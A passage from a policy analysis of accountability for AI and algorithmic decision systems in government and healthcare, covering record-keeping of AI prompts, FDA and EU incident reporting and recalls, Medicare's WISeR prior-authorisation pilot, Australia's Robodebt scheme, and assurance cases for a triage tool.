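| Log of all employees' AI use | Not a record until the agency uses it, for example in an investigation |
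| Unmodified commercial software such as ChatGPT | Not a record |

Even when a record exists, the agency may not keep it for long. Agencies can destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they no longer need them. They can destroy "intermediary" records once they have used them to create a later record.

Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise a claimant's file, reads the summary on the chatbot's website and then writes a letter refusing the claim. Her reliance on the summary is a reason to treat it as a record. But she never saved it in an agency system, and the National Archives does not necessarily treat material on an outside platform as "received" by the agency. If she did save it, the agency might class it as an intermediary record and delete it once the letter is written. The claimant could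 then appeal, and no one would be able to check whether the summary left out her medical evidence.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) also objects that the public apparently had no chance to comment on the policy.

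Agencies have a reasonable case for leaving some material out of their records. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across government in May, and storing all their abandoned queries would serve little purpose. The National Archives also reminds agencies that their records policies must protect the rights of people affected by government action. But the critics are right that the guidance's central weakness is that whether a prompt becomes a record can depend on whether someone chose to save it. For high-risk systems, an agency should automatically save every interaction about a named person and keep it with the case file, which the guidance does not prevent.

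Other record-keeping rules may be broader. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* explains that North Carolina's retention requirements apply to prompts and AI-generated records. OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, a proposal on a federal contracting site, would have had agencies keep full session logs for chatbots, and input and output logs for decisions made without a human.

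Whether the public can obtain officials' conversations with AI is also disputed. Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026) presents media lawyer Steve Zansberg's view that officials' prompts and outputs should generally be open to records requests. Reporters in Washington State used such a request to obtain city employees' ChatGPT conversations, which revealed alleged bid-rigging. The US housing department refused a similar request about its policy-making, arguing that internal deliberations are privileged. As of September 2026, no court had published a ruling on the question.

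### Approving changes in advance

If every improvement to a device needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave an ageing model in place. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes together with the device. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the contents the agency recommended in the December 2024 version of its guidance:

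1. the planned modifications
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

FDA's current guidance on predetermined change control plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a manufacturer does not have to submit a new marketing application for each change the plan covers, though other changes may still require one.

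A plan for the sepsis tool might allow yearly retraining as long as the new version still catches 80% of cases in a fixed set of test records. Because the set is fixed, a version released in 2028 could pass on records from 2024 and still do badly on current patients. Changes made under the plan also need no new clearance, which would otherwise alert the hospital. The hospital should therefore ask for the plan before buying the tool and retest the tool after each change.

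Products built on a general language model are harder to fit into such a plan. NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* examines whether a plan could cover rewriting the prompts or replacing the underlying model with a newer one, such as Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6. The team explored this with a summarisation tool, along with using monitoring data to trigger planned changes. Because the team used synthetic data, the work can show how to write and run a plan, but not whether the plan would protect patients.

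The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled testing does not sufficiently reproduce real-world performance, and that manufacturers should design their monitoring from the outset. Phase 2 ended in March 2026 and involved seven products chosen from 51 applications. In October the regulator opened applications for phase 3, which will focus on surveillance after sale and on managing devices safely throughout their lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA's *AI Airlock* invites applications from academics and developers of related tools as well as device manufacturers. This change is useful because hospitals need monitoring tools that do not come from the company whose product is being monitored.

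### Who must report what

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan, and they can ask deployers for data. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a benefits system. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone may have died as a result. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

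Deployers must tell both the provider and the authority about a serious incident, which makes the flow of information less closed than in the 2021 draft. The two articles will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported through the separate system for medical devices.

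That system was not built for software that is wrong some of the time. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, and basic facts were often missing:

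| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The labels were unreliable too. Two reports recorded the deaths of people who used a blood glucose monitor, but neither indicated that the device was involved. A missed heart condition was labelled as an injury from the device, although the manufacturer traced it to an analyst's mistake. By contrast, two reports about a monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts were labelled as malfunctions, and only the text showed how dangerous the fault could be.

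More complete incident reports would still miss errors that show up only across many patients. A model that gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease may be working correctly even if she turns out to be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no single case would prompt a report. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes in training data and conditions of use, and check performance across groups. This would help, but a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed, so deployers would have to supply their monitoring results as well.

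Databases in other countries do not fill the gaps. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices contain AI. China and India did not give the public access to their incident databases, Singapore limited access to manufacturers and health professionals, and the EU's shared database did not yet have its incident section.

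### What recalls reveal

A recall in the United States can mean a correction, such as a software fix, as well as removal from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers had begun 43.4% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for devices cleared by the 510(k) route in general. Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices are too recent to have had late recalls. Even so, hospitals should watch a device most closely in the first year after clearance.

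Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest this may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. Another possibility is that publicly traded companies sell more units, so more users find the faults.

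The link between validation and recalls looks weaker in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Ren, Zheng and colleagues accounted for whether a device includes hardware. Devices with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall risk of pure software. For a typical device with no recorded safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Hospitals have good reasons to demand clinical evidence, but a lower risk of recall is one of the less certain ones.

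Ren and colleagues also compared MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries. Only 16 of the 77 devices found in either source appeared in both, perhaps partly because some were not on sale in Europe. Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source. A buyer who finds no reports in one database therefore has little evidence that a device is safe.

### Confidential or public reports

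Many incidents never reach a database. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives three reasons why device incidents in general are under-reported: staff don't recognise that a device played a part, don't know how to report the incident, or work in a culture where people don't report. Among 266 reports on machine-learning devices cited in *From model failure to system harm*, 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses normally outnumber injuries, so most near misses probably went unreported.

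| | Confidential reports | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| What they reveal | Near misses, staff mistakes and workarounds, technical causes | Which products fail, how often the same fault recurs, whether anyone fixed it |
| Who can use them | The hospital, the provider and the regulator | Also other buyers, patients, researchers and journalists |
| What they discourage | Outside pressure to fix the fault, and comparison between products | Candour from staff who fear blame and from companies that fear lawsuits |

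Public counts of incident reports can also make honest manufacturers look worse, since, as Babic and colleagues note, those with the most reports may simply be the most diligent. Publishing the number of uses beside the number of reports would reduce this unfairness. For example, 50 reports from a million uses is a rate of 5 per 100,000, while 5 reports from 10,000 uses is a rate of 50 per 100,000. A careless company could still keep its rate low by not reporting incidents.

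Staff should be able to report in confidence, as pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States do through a system run by NASA, which removes names before it publishes reports. The regulator should receive the full technical details. By a fixed date, the public should be told the product's name and version, the type of fault, the number of people affected and the fix. Confidentiality should protect staff who admit their own mistakes, such as a nurse who ignored an alert, but it should not keep the name of a faulty product from the public.

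## Assigning responsibility, enforcing it and correcting wrong decisions

An incident report leads to a fix only if someone has a duty to act on it and someone else can impose consequences for ignoring it. The provider, the deployer and the professional who reads the output each control part of the result, so each can blame the others. Hospitals and agencies can prevent much of this blame-shifting by setting out each party's duties in writing before a system goes live.

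### Matching duties to control

Each duty should go to the party that can carry it out. For example, only the provider can retrain the model, and only the hospital can decide how many nurses answer the model's alerts.

| Party | Main duties | Who can demand answers | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Accurate documents, repairs, incident reports | Product regulator, deployer (under the contract), courts | Fines, recall, withheld fees, damages |
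| Deployer | Local tests, thresholds, staffing, monitoring, correction of decisions | Sector regulator, public auditor, tribunals, courts | Order to stop, loss of funding, reversed decisions, damages |
| Professional user | Judgement in the individual case, reports of faults | Employer, licensing board, courts | Discipline, loss of licence, damages |
| Regulator | Checks on systems, action on reports | Legislature, public auditor, courts | Public criticism, budget cuts, new law, court orders |

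It is fair to blame the professional user for a wrong decision only if she had the time, information and authority to disagree with the system, though organisations are often tempted to blame her because her name is on the decision. If five in six sepsis alerts are false and a nurse dismisses a true one, the hospital's choice of alert threshold made her mistake likely, and an inquiry should examine that choice too. Within each organisation, one named person, rather than a committee, should be responsible for each duty so that a regulator can get a clear answer.

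The bodies in the third column have different strengths. Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. But each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, and a fine is a weak penalty for them. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of childcare claimants' nationality data, but this only moved money from one public account to another. An order to stop using a system or to reopen past decisions helps the people affected more than a fine does.

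Courts can award damages and strike down a system, but only after someone sues. Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, and some recipients lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order against the system because the state had probably skipped the public notice required for a new rule. The claimants did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate, which would have been much harder.

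The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, will make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive does not cover the loss of a benefit, so it will not help someone whom an agency wrongly refused housing support.

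Public auditors can usually obtain documents but can only recommend changes, so they depend on legislatures to act. Legislatures have the strongest powers but use them least often. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits affair, years after families had begun to complain.

### US nondiscrimination duties for clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule and can demand corrective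 action or, as a last resort, move to end a hospital's federal funding.

The duty to search has a large gap. The tool that gave Black patients lower scores because it predicted costs did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked only inputs would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but someone first has to find the bias by comparing patients' actual needs.

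The rule also generally binds the hospital, not the company that built the tool. The Office for Civil Rights said it would consider the hospital's size and what the developer had told the hospital about the tool when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable. After the federal model card ends on 28 December, many hospitals will know less about the tools they use. The office should therefore also consider whether a hospital tried to get the information. Otherwise, hospitals will be able to use their lack of information as a defence.

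### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In January 2026, CMS began the WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031 and covers 13 services, including spinal steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask a private company for approval before treatment, which is called prior authorisation. If the doctor doesn't ask, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The companies use AI to help with these reviews.

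CMS has serious reasons for the pilot. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the chosen services as sources of fraud and waste that can also harm patients who don't need them. *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the CMS notice that launched the pilot, cites an earlier prior authorisation scheme for ambulance journeys that did not harm quality of care or access to it. The comparison is imperfect because Medicare's regular claims contractors, which handle its other prior authorisations, are paid the cost of their reviews, while the WISeR companies are paid a share of the spending they prevent.

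CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out how this works. When a company refuses a request, CMS takes the average regional spending on the service and pays the company a percentage, adjusted for quality. Several safeguards are meant to deter wrongful refusals:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each review.
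- The company is paid only once per patient for a given service, and not at all if a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal.
- CMS audits decisions, and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

These safeguards are real, but the quality adjustment is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained a CMS guide under which low scores cut payments by only 5–10% (EFF, 2026). Suppose a service costs $5,000 on average and the company's share is 20%, the maximum given in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). A refusal earns the company $1,000, or $900 after a 10% cut for poor quality, and an approval earns it nothing. The required clinician is one of the company's own reviewers. A reviewer whose employer gains nothing from a refusal would be a stronger safeguard.

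### The warning letters and the lawsuit that released them

Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about failures. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes the letters and the replies that CMS released with them:

| Company and state | Date of letter | What CMS found | Reply in the released records |
|---|---|---|---|
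| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, against a limit of three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a rushed start and technical faults, which it said did not affect clinical review |
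| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's pay. CMS should publish whether it carried out the threat. Virtix did answer the press. The Spokesman-Review reported in March that the company acknowledged delays and their effect on patients, and attributed the delays to an unexpectedly high number of requests. In May, Virtix acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

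Some of the trouble was foreseeable. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. CMS still launched on schedule. It did postpone two of the planned services in April, as Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) notes.

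The public has the letters because EFF sued. On 29 January, EFF filed a freedom-of-information request for the contracts, tests and audits. The law gave CMS 20 working days to respond in substance, but CMS had released nothing by 25 March, so EFF went to court. CMS has since handed over about 1,000 pages, which EFF published in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that CMS also handed over more than 800 further pages, which EFF published on 27 October. EFF says the records include the agreements with all six companies and the applications of 66 firms.

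The lawsuit got the full set of letters released, but more than seven months after CMS had sent the last of them, and EFF says important questions about the companies' AI remain open. Few patients or doctors could bring such a case. An agency that pays private companies to review care should publish its warning letters within about a month, with patients' details removed.

### Who answers for a refusal

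The companies have been unclear about who decides on denials. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that the head of Humata, the Oklahoma contractor, suggested that CMS had authority over them, and Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, referred questions to CMS. An engineer told the outlet that CMS employees made the final decisions.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (May 2026) found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, because Medicare's claims contractors must follow their decisions. Each company should therefore be accountable for every refusal it makes, and CMS should be accountable for choosing, paying and supervising the companies.

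GAO concluded that the launch notice was a rule, which CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that the pilot changed no coverage criteria. GAO reasoned that new decision-makers who are paid differently could change the outcome of claims. It did not find that the pilot causes wrongful refusals, and said the pilot's ultimate effects were unclear.

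The decision gave Congress a fast route to repeal, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering repeal. The full set of warning letters became public three months after that vote. In June a House committee had approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December. So far, the official finding that CMS skipped a legal step has had no consequence for the agency.

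### What the Texas approval rates can show

The Texas approval rates mentioned earlier, 62% at first and 84% after human review, did not come from the released records. EFF quoted them in its March complaint, before CMS had released any records, and credited *The Washington Post*. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also traces them to the newspaper's research service. EFF's September account of the records gives no approval rate for Texas.

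The wording also varies. Medicare Policy Initiative refers to "initial approval" and PYMNTS to approval on first submission, but neither phrase necessarily means that AI alone made the first decision. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* could be read to mean that humans approved 84% of the requests the AI had denied, which would be a very different result.

If the figures hold, 38 of every 100 requests were not approved at first, and clinicians then approved 22 of those (58%) and refused 16. If anything, this is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the clinicians did not simply confirm the first result. The 58% is not an error rate for denials, because nobody had yet refused those 22 requests. Some doctors may also have supplied a missing document before the clinicians decided.

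The error rate for denials is the share of the 16 final denials in which the request met Medicare's criteria. The rate would be 12.5% if two requests did and 50% if eight did, and the published figures are consistent with both. To find the true rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denials. Comparing the 84% with the 92% or more that private Medicare insurers approve doesn't help much, because CMS chose services it believed doctors overused.

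### What the records leave open about patient harm

The records clearly show delays. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the limit is normally three. In feedback on the Ohio contractor, doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited for spinal procedures. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, which published the survey, adds that hospitals there have hired more staff to handle the requests. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent 10 hours on the road, over two trips, for one injection.

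Waiting in pain is a harm, and there is little reason to doubt these accounts. But they come mostly from doctors and hospitals that lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, and nobody has counted how many patients had similar experiences. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. The records do not show how many of those refusals were wrong. Hanson points out that the letters also do not show that patients lost medically necessary care, or how individual patients fared. It is also unknown how many patients avoided a useless operation, which is the benefit CMS hopes for.

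CMS could answer much of this itself, since it said in its call for applications that it would collect the outcomes of resubmissions and appeals. Yet in June, the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot. Publishing those outcomes by company and service would let outsiders see where refusals are most often reversed on resubmission or appeal.

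### Robodebt: four years of ignored warnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 despite legal warnings and repeated losses before a tribunal. It used arithmetic rather than AI. The welfare agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight unless they could prove otherwise.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed a benefit only in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the agency would demand A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$2,600, even though she had reported everything correctly.

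A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the law, and that the proposal sent to cabinet omitted the warning. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. Officials also misled the Ombudsman during the office's 2017 investigation of the scheme. Several people inside government knew of the problem, but the bodies that could have stopped the scheme did not get the full facts.

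The tribunal had the facts but could decide only one case at a time. From 2017, some of its members ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling for the person concerned, did not appeal, and kept using the method on everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

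By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It repaid about A$750 million, cancelled the remaining debts and settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation. Claimants later reopened the case with evidence that the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

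A simple rule would have ended the scheme much sooner. When an agency loses a case because of its method, rather than the facts of one person's case, it should appeal by a fixed date or stop using the method, and tell the legislature which it has chosen.

### Why appeals understate error

An agency can't measure its mistakes by counting successful appeals. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If ten of those 100 appeal and eight win, the agency can truthfully report reversing only 0.8% of its refusals, even though 10% were wrong.

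In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the requests that private Medicare insurers refused and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Center for Medicare Advocacy figures cited in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. For every 1,000 refusals, that is 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. Nobody re-examined the other 880 refusals, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

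The 80% figure is no better an estimate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Only a review of cases that nobody appealed can narrow the range. The health department's inspector general reviewed refused requests and reported in 2022 that 13% had met Medicare's rules.

WISeR's appeal figures will probably miss even more. A patient cannot formally appeal when a company refuses a request, although her doctor can resubmit it. She can appeal only after she has had the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim, by which time she may owe the money. A patient who can't take that risk goes without the treatment and never appears in the appeal figures, but the company is still paid for refusing her.

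### Correcting similar cases without waiting for appeals

Agencies should publish how many decisions they made, how many people appealed, how many decisions they reversed and the main reason for each reversal. The reasons matter most, because 30 reversals that all involve loans counted as wages suggest a fault in the program, while 30 with different causes suggest ordinary mistakes. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's tribunal publish its legally significant welfare decisions, which would let claimants and their advisers spot such patterns too.

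When a reversal points to a fault that probably affected other people, the agency should:

1. stop collecting debts and issuing refusals that rely on the same method
2. search its logs for every decision with the same program version and the same feature, such as a regular payment from a private person
3. review a random sample of 100 of them
4. decide all of them again if the sample contains more than a few errors, starting with people who lost housing or treatment
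5. pay what it owes with interest, repair the knock-on damage and publish the totals

A large search of old cases takes caseworkers away from new applicants, so the agency should first check the sample of 100 decisions to see whether the search is needed. If one decision is wrong, the agency can write to the people concerned and offer a review. If 40 are wrong, relying on appeals would leave most of the victims uncompensated.

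Returning the money is often not enough. A family that lost its home because of a false debt needs help with housing as well as a refund, and a patient whose treatment came too late may need further care. If the agency's logs are too poor to identify who was affected, it should offer a new decision to everyone who was refused under the faulty version, without asking them to prove that the program was wrong.

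## Combining disclosure, testing, audit and enforcement in one framework

A hospital can list its AI systems, test them, pay for audits and keep good logs, yet have nobody who can explain how this work shows that a tool is safe to use. Different people do the work at different times, which leaves gaps between the pieces. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam programme, argues that a hospital has to ask both whether a model is safe and whether its own staff are using the system safely for the purpose they have in mind.

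An assurance case sets out in writing a claim about what the system achieves and where, the evidence for the claim, an argument that connects the two, and the conditions under which the case lapses. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long written such cases. In England, clinical safety standards have required both the makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to write one.

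### A case for a triage tool

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a tool that suggests how urgently each arriving adult needs care, and a nurse can change the suggestion. The worst likely error is sending a critically ill patient to the waiting room. In the year before the hospital introduced the tool, nurses sent 8% of critically ill adults there, so the hospital claims that "when trained nurses use version 3 in our emergency department, they send no more than 8% of critically ill adults to the waiting room."

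Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Published evidence | Evidence for regulators and auditors only | Finding that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool predicts the right thing | The provider's definition of "critically ill" | Two doctors' review of 100 patient records | The doctors reject the definition in more than 10 records |
| Nurses using the tool miss few critically ill patients | 16 of 360 missed in a pilot | Results for each patient | Nine or more missed in any 100 cases |
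| Nurses notice when the tool is wrong | They corrected 26 of 30 planted errors | The test cases, so that nobody can rehearse them | Fewer than 20 corrected in the yearly retest |
| The hospital can detect faults and work without the tool | Alarm levels, the named owner, the result of a switch-off drill | Logs and security details | Two monthly reviews missed in a row |

The pilot had 16 misses among 360 patients, a rate of 4.4% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 7.1%. Even the upper end of that interval is below the limit, so the miss rate was acceptable. The first claim shows that the hospital counted the right patients, and the last two claims give reasons to expect the rate to stay acceptable.

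The pilot also included 40 critically ill patients who needed an interpreter, and nurses using the tool missed four of them. The confidence interval for this miss rate runs from about 4% to 23%, which is too wide to support the claim. The hospital therefore leaves these patients out of the case, and nurses assess them without the tool until there is more evidence.

The hospital stops using the tool immediately if it misses nine or more cases in a batch of 100. If the true miss rate is still 4.4%, a batch will reach nine by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 12%, about 86% of batches will reach nine. A false alarm does little harm because nurses can assess patients unaided, as they did before. After any other defeating finding, the hospital has a month to repair the assurance case or withdraw the tool.

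The whole case lapses after a year, or earlier if the provider changes the model, the hospital changes a threshold, or another department wants to use the tool. Similarly, under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department that significantly modifies a system must complete a new impact assessment.

This case compares the pilot with the previous year, but the department may have been quieter during the pilot. The hospital should state this weakness in the case. Running the two methods in alternate weeks would have given better evidence.

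People who write assurance cases tend to look for evidence that they are right. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. A public review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A hospital should therefore ask someone outside the project to challenge its assurance case, and publish any objection it can't answer.

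### How the parts depend on each other

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides ways of verifying a system into controls, which concern procedures and documents, and tests, which measure what the system does. Five of its seven ways to verify robustness and safety are tests, but all seven of its ways to verify human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. A nurse who can override a tool may still not notice that it is wrong, as the experiment with biased chest X-ray models showed. The triage case includes planted errors for this reason.

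Each kind of evidence depends on an earlier one. An auditor can't judge whether 16 misses are too many unless the hospital has documented whom it counts as critically ill and what miss rate it accepts. Nine misses in 100 cases are alarming only because the pilot established a baseline miss rate of 4.4%. A regulator needs a specific finding before it can impose a sanction. A finding that the hospital kept using the tool after two batches exceeded its own limit can justify an order to stop, but a finding that staff have concerns about AI probably can't.

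Disclosure also depends on enforcement. If nobody can impose consequences, a hospital has little reason to make a claim specific enough for an audit to disprove. It can promise instead that the tool "supports safe care", which is too vague for any audit result to contradict.

In M-25-21, the US government's policy on its own use of AI, OMB writes that each safeguard "can function independently from the other risk management practices". This is a legal precaution to keep the others in force if a court blocks one. But the statement is misleading as a description of assurance, because an agency that skips the first test has nothing to compare its monitoring results with.

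### Five frameworks

Hospitals and agencies rarely have to design all this from nothing. Five frameworks cover much of it:

- Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. It has to include written procedures for design, testing, data, risk, monitoring, incident reports and records, and state which managers and staff are responsible for what.
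- M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI in US federal agencies.
- Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people.
- The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, confidential incident reports, risk and bias, and training.
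- The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is for any organisation. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

| Framework | Binding? | Who discloses | Who tests | Who checks independently | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, including Article 17 | Yes, on providers, from December 2027 at the earliest | Provider, to authorities and deployers | Provider | An outside body for some systems | National authorities; deployers must suspend use if they see a serious risk |
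| M-25-21 | Yes, on federal agencies | Agency, in its inventory | Agency | A reviewer who may work for the same agency | The agency |
| Canada's directive | Yes, on federal departments | Department, before launch | Department | Peer reviewers, from the second of four impact levels | The department; the highest level needs Treasury Board approval to start |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | Hospital, to patients and staff | Hospital, using the provider's information | Nobody has to | The hospital |
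| NIST framework | No | The organisation decides | The organisation | Suggests outside assessors, or staff who did not build the system | The organisation |

Of these five, only the AI Act expressly lets an outside authority stop a system that is already in use. Under the other four, the organisation that chose the system decides whether to keep it. None of the five lets the people affected stop a system themselves, so they have to persuade a regulator or a court.

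The AI Act is weaker on local testing. Article 17 binds the provider, and the Act does not expressly require a hospital to measure accuracy on its own patients before it starts using a tool. M-25-21 does give the agency that job. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* counts seven minimum practices:

1. testing before deployment
2. an impact assessment before deployment
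3. continued monitoring
4. training for the people who operate the system
5. human oversight, with a way to intervene
6. remedies or appeals for affected people
7. consultation with users and the public

The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose, data quality, likely effects, costs, a schedule for reassessment and an independent review, according to FairNow, a company that sells AI governance software. If an agency can't reduce the risks enough, it must stop using the system.

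These duties bind officials, but OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't win a case merely by showing that an agency skipped a test. The memorandum covers AI that companies use on an agency's behalf, and Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* lists the allocation of care under public insurance among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Medicare's WISeR pilot therefore appears to need all seven practices, unless officials have documented why the presumption doesn't apply. A patient refused treatment could cite the policy in a complaint, but would need another legal ground to sue.

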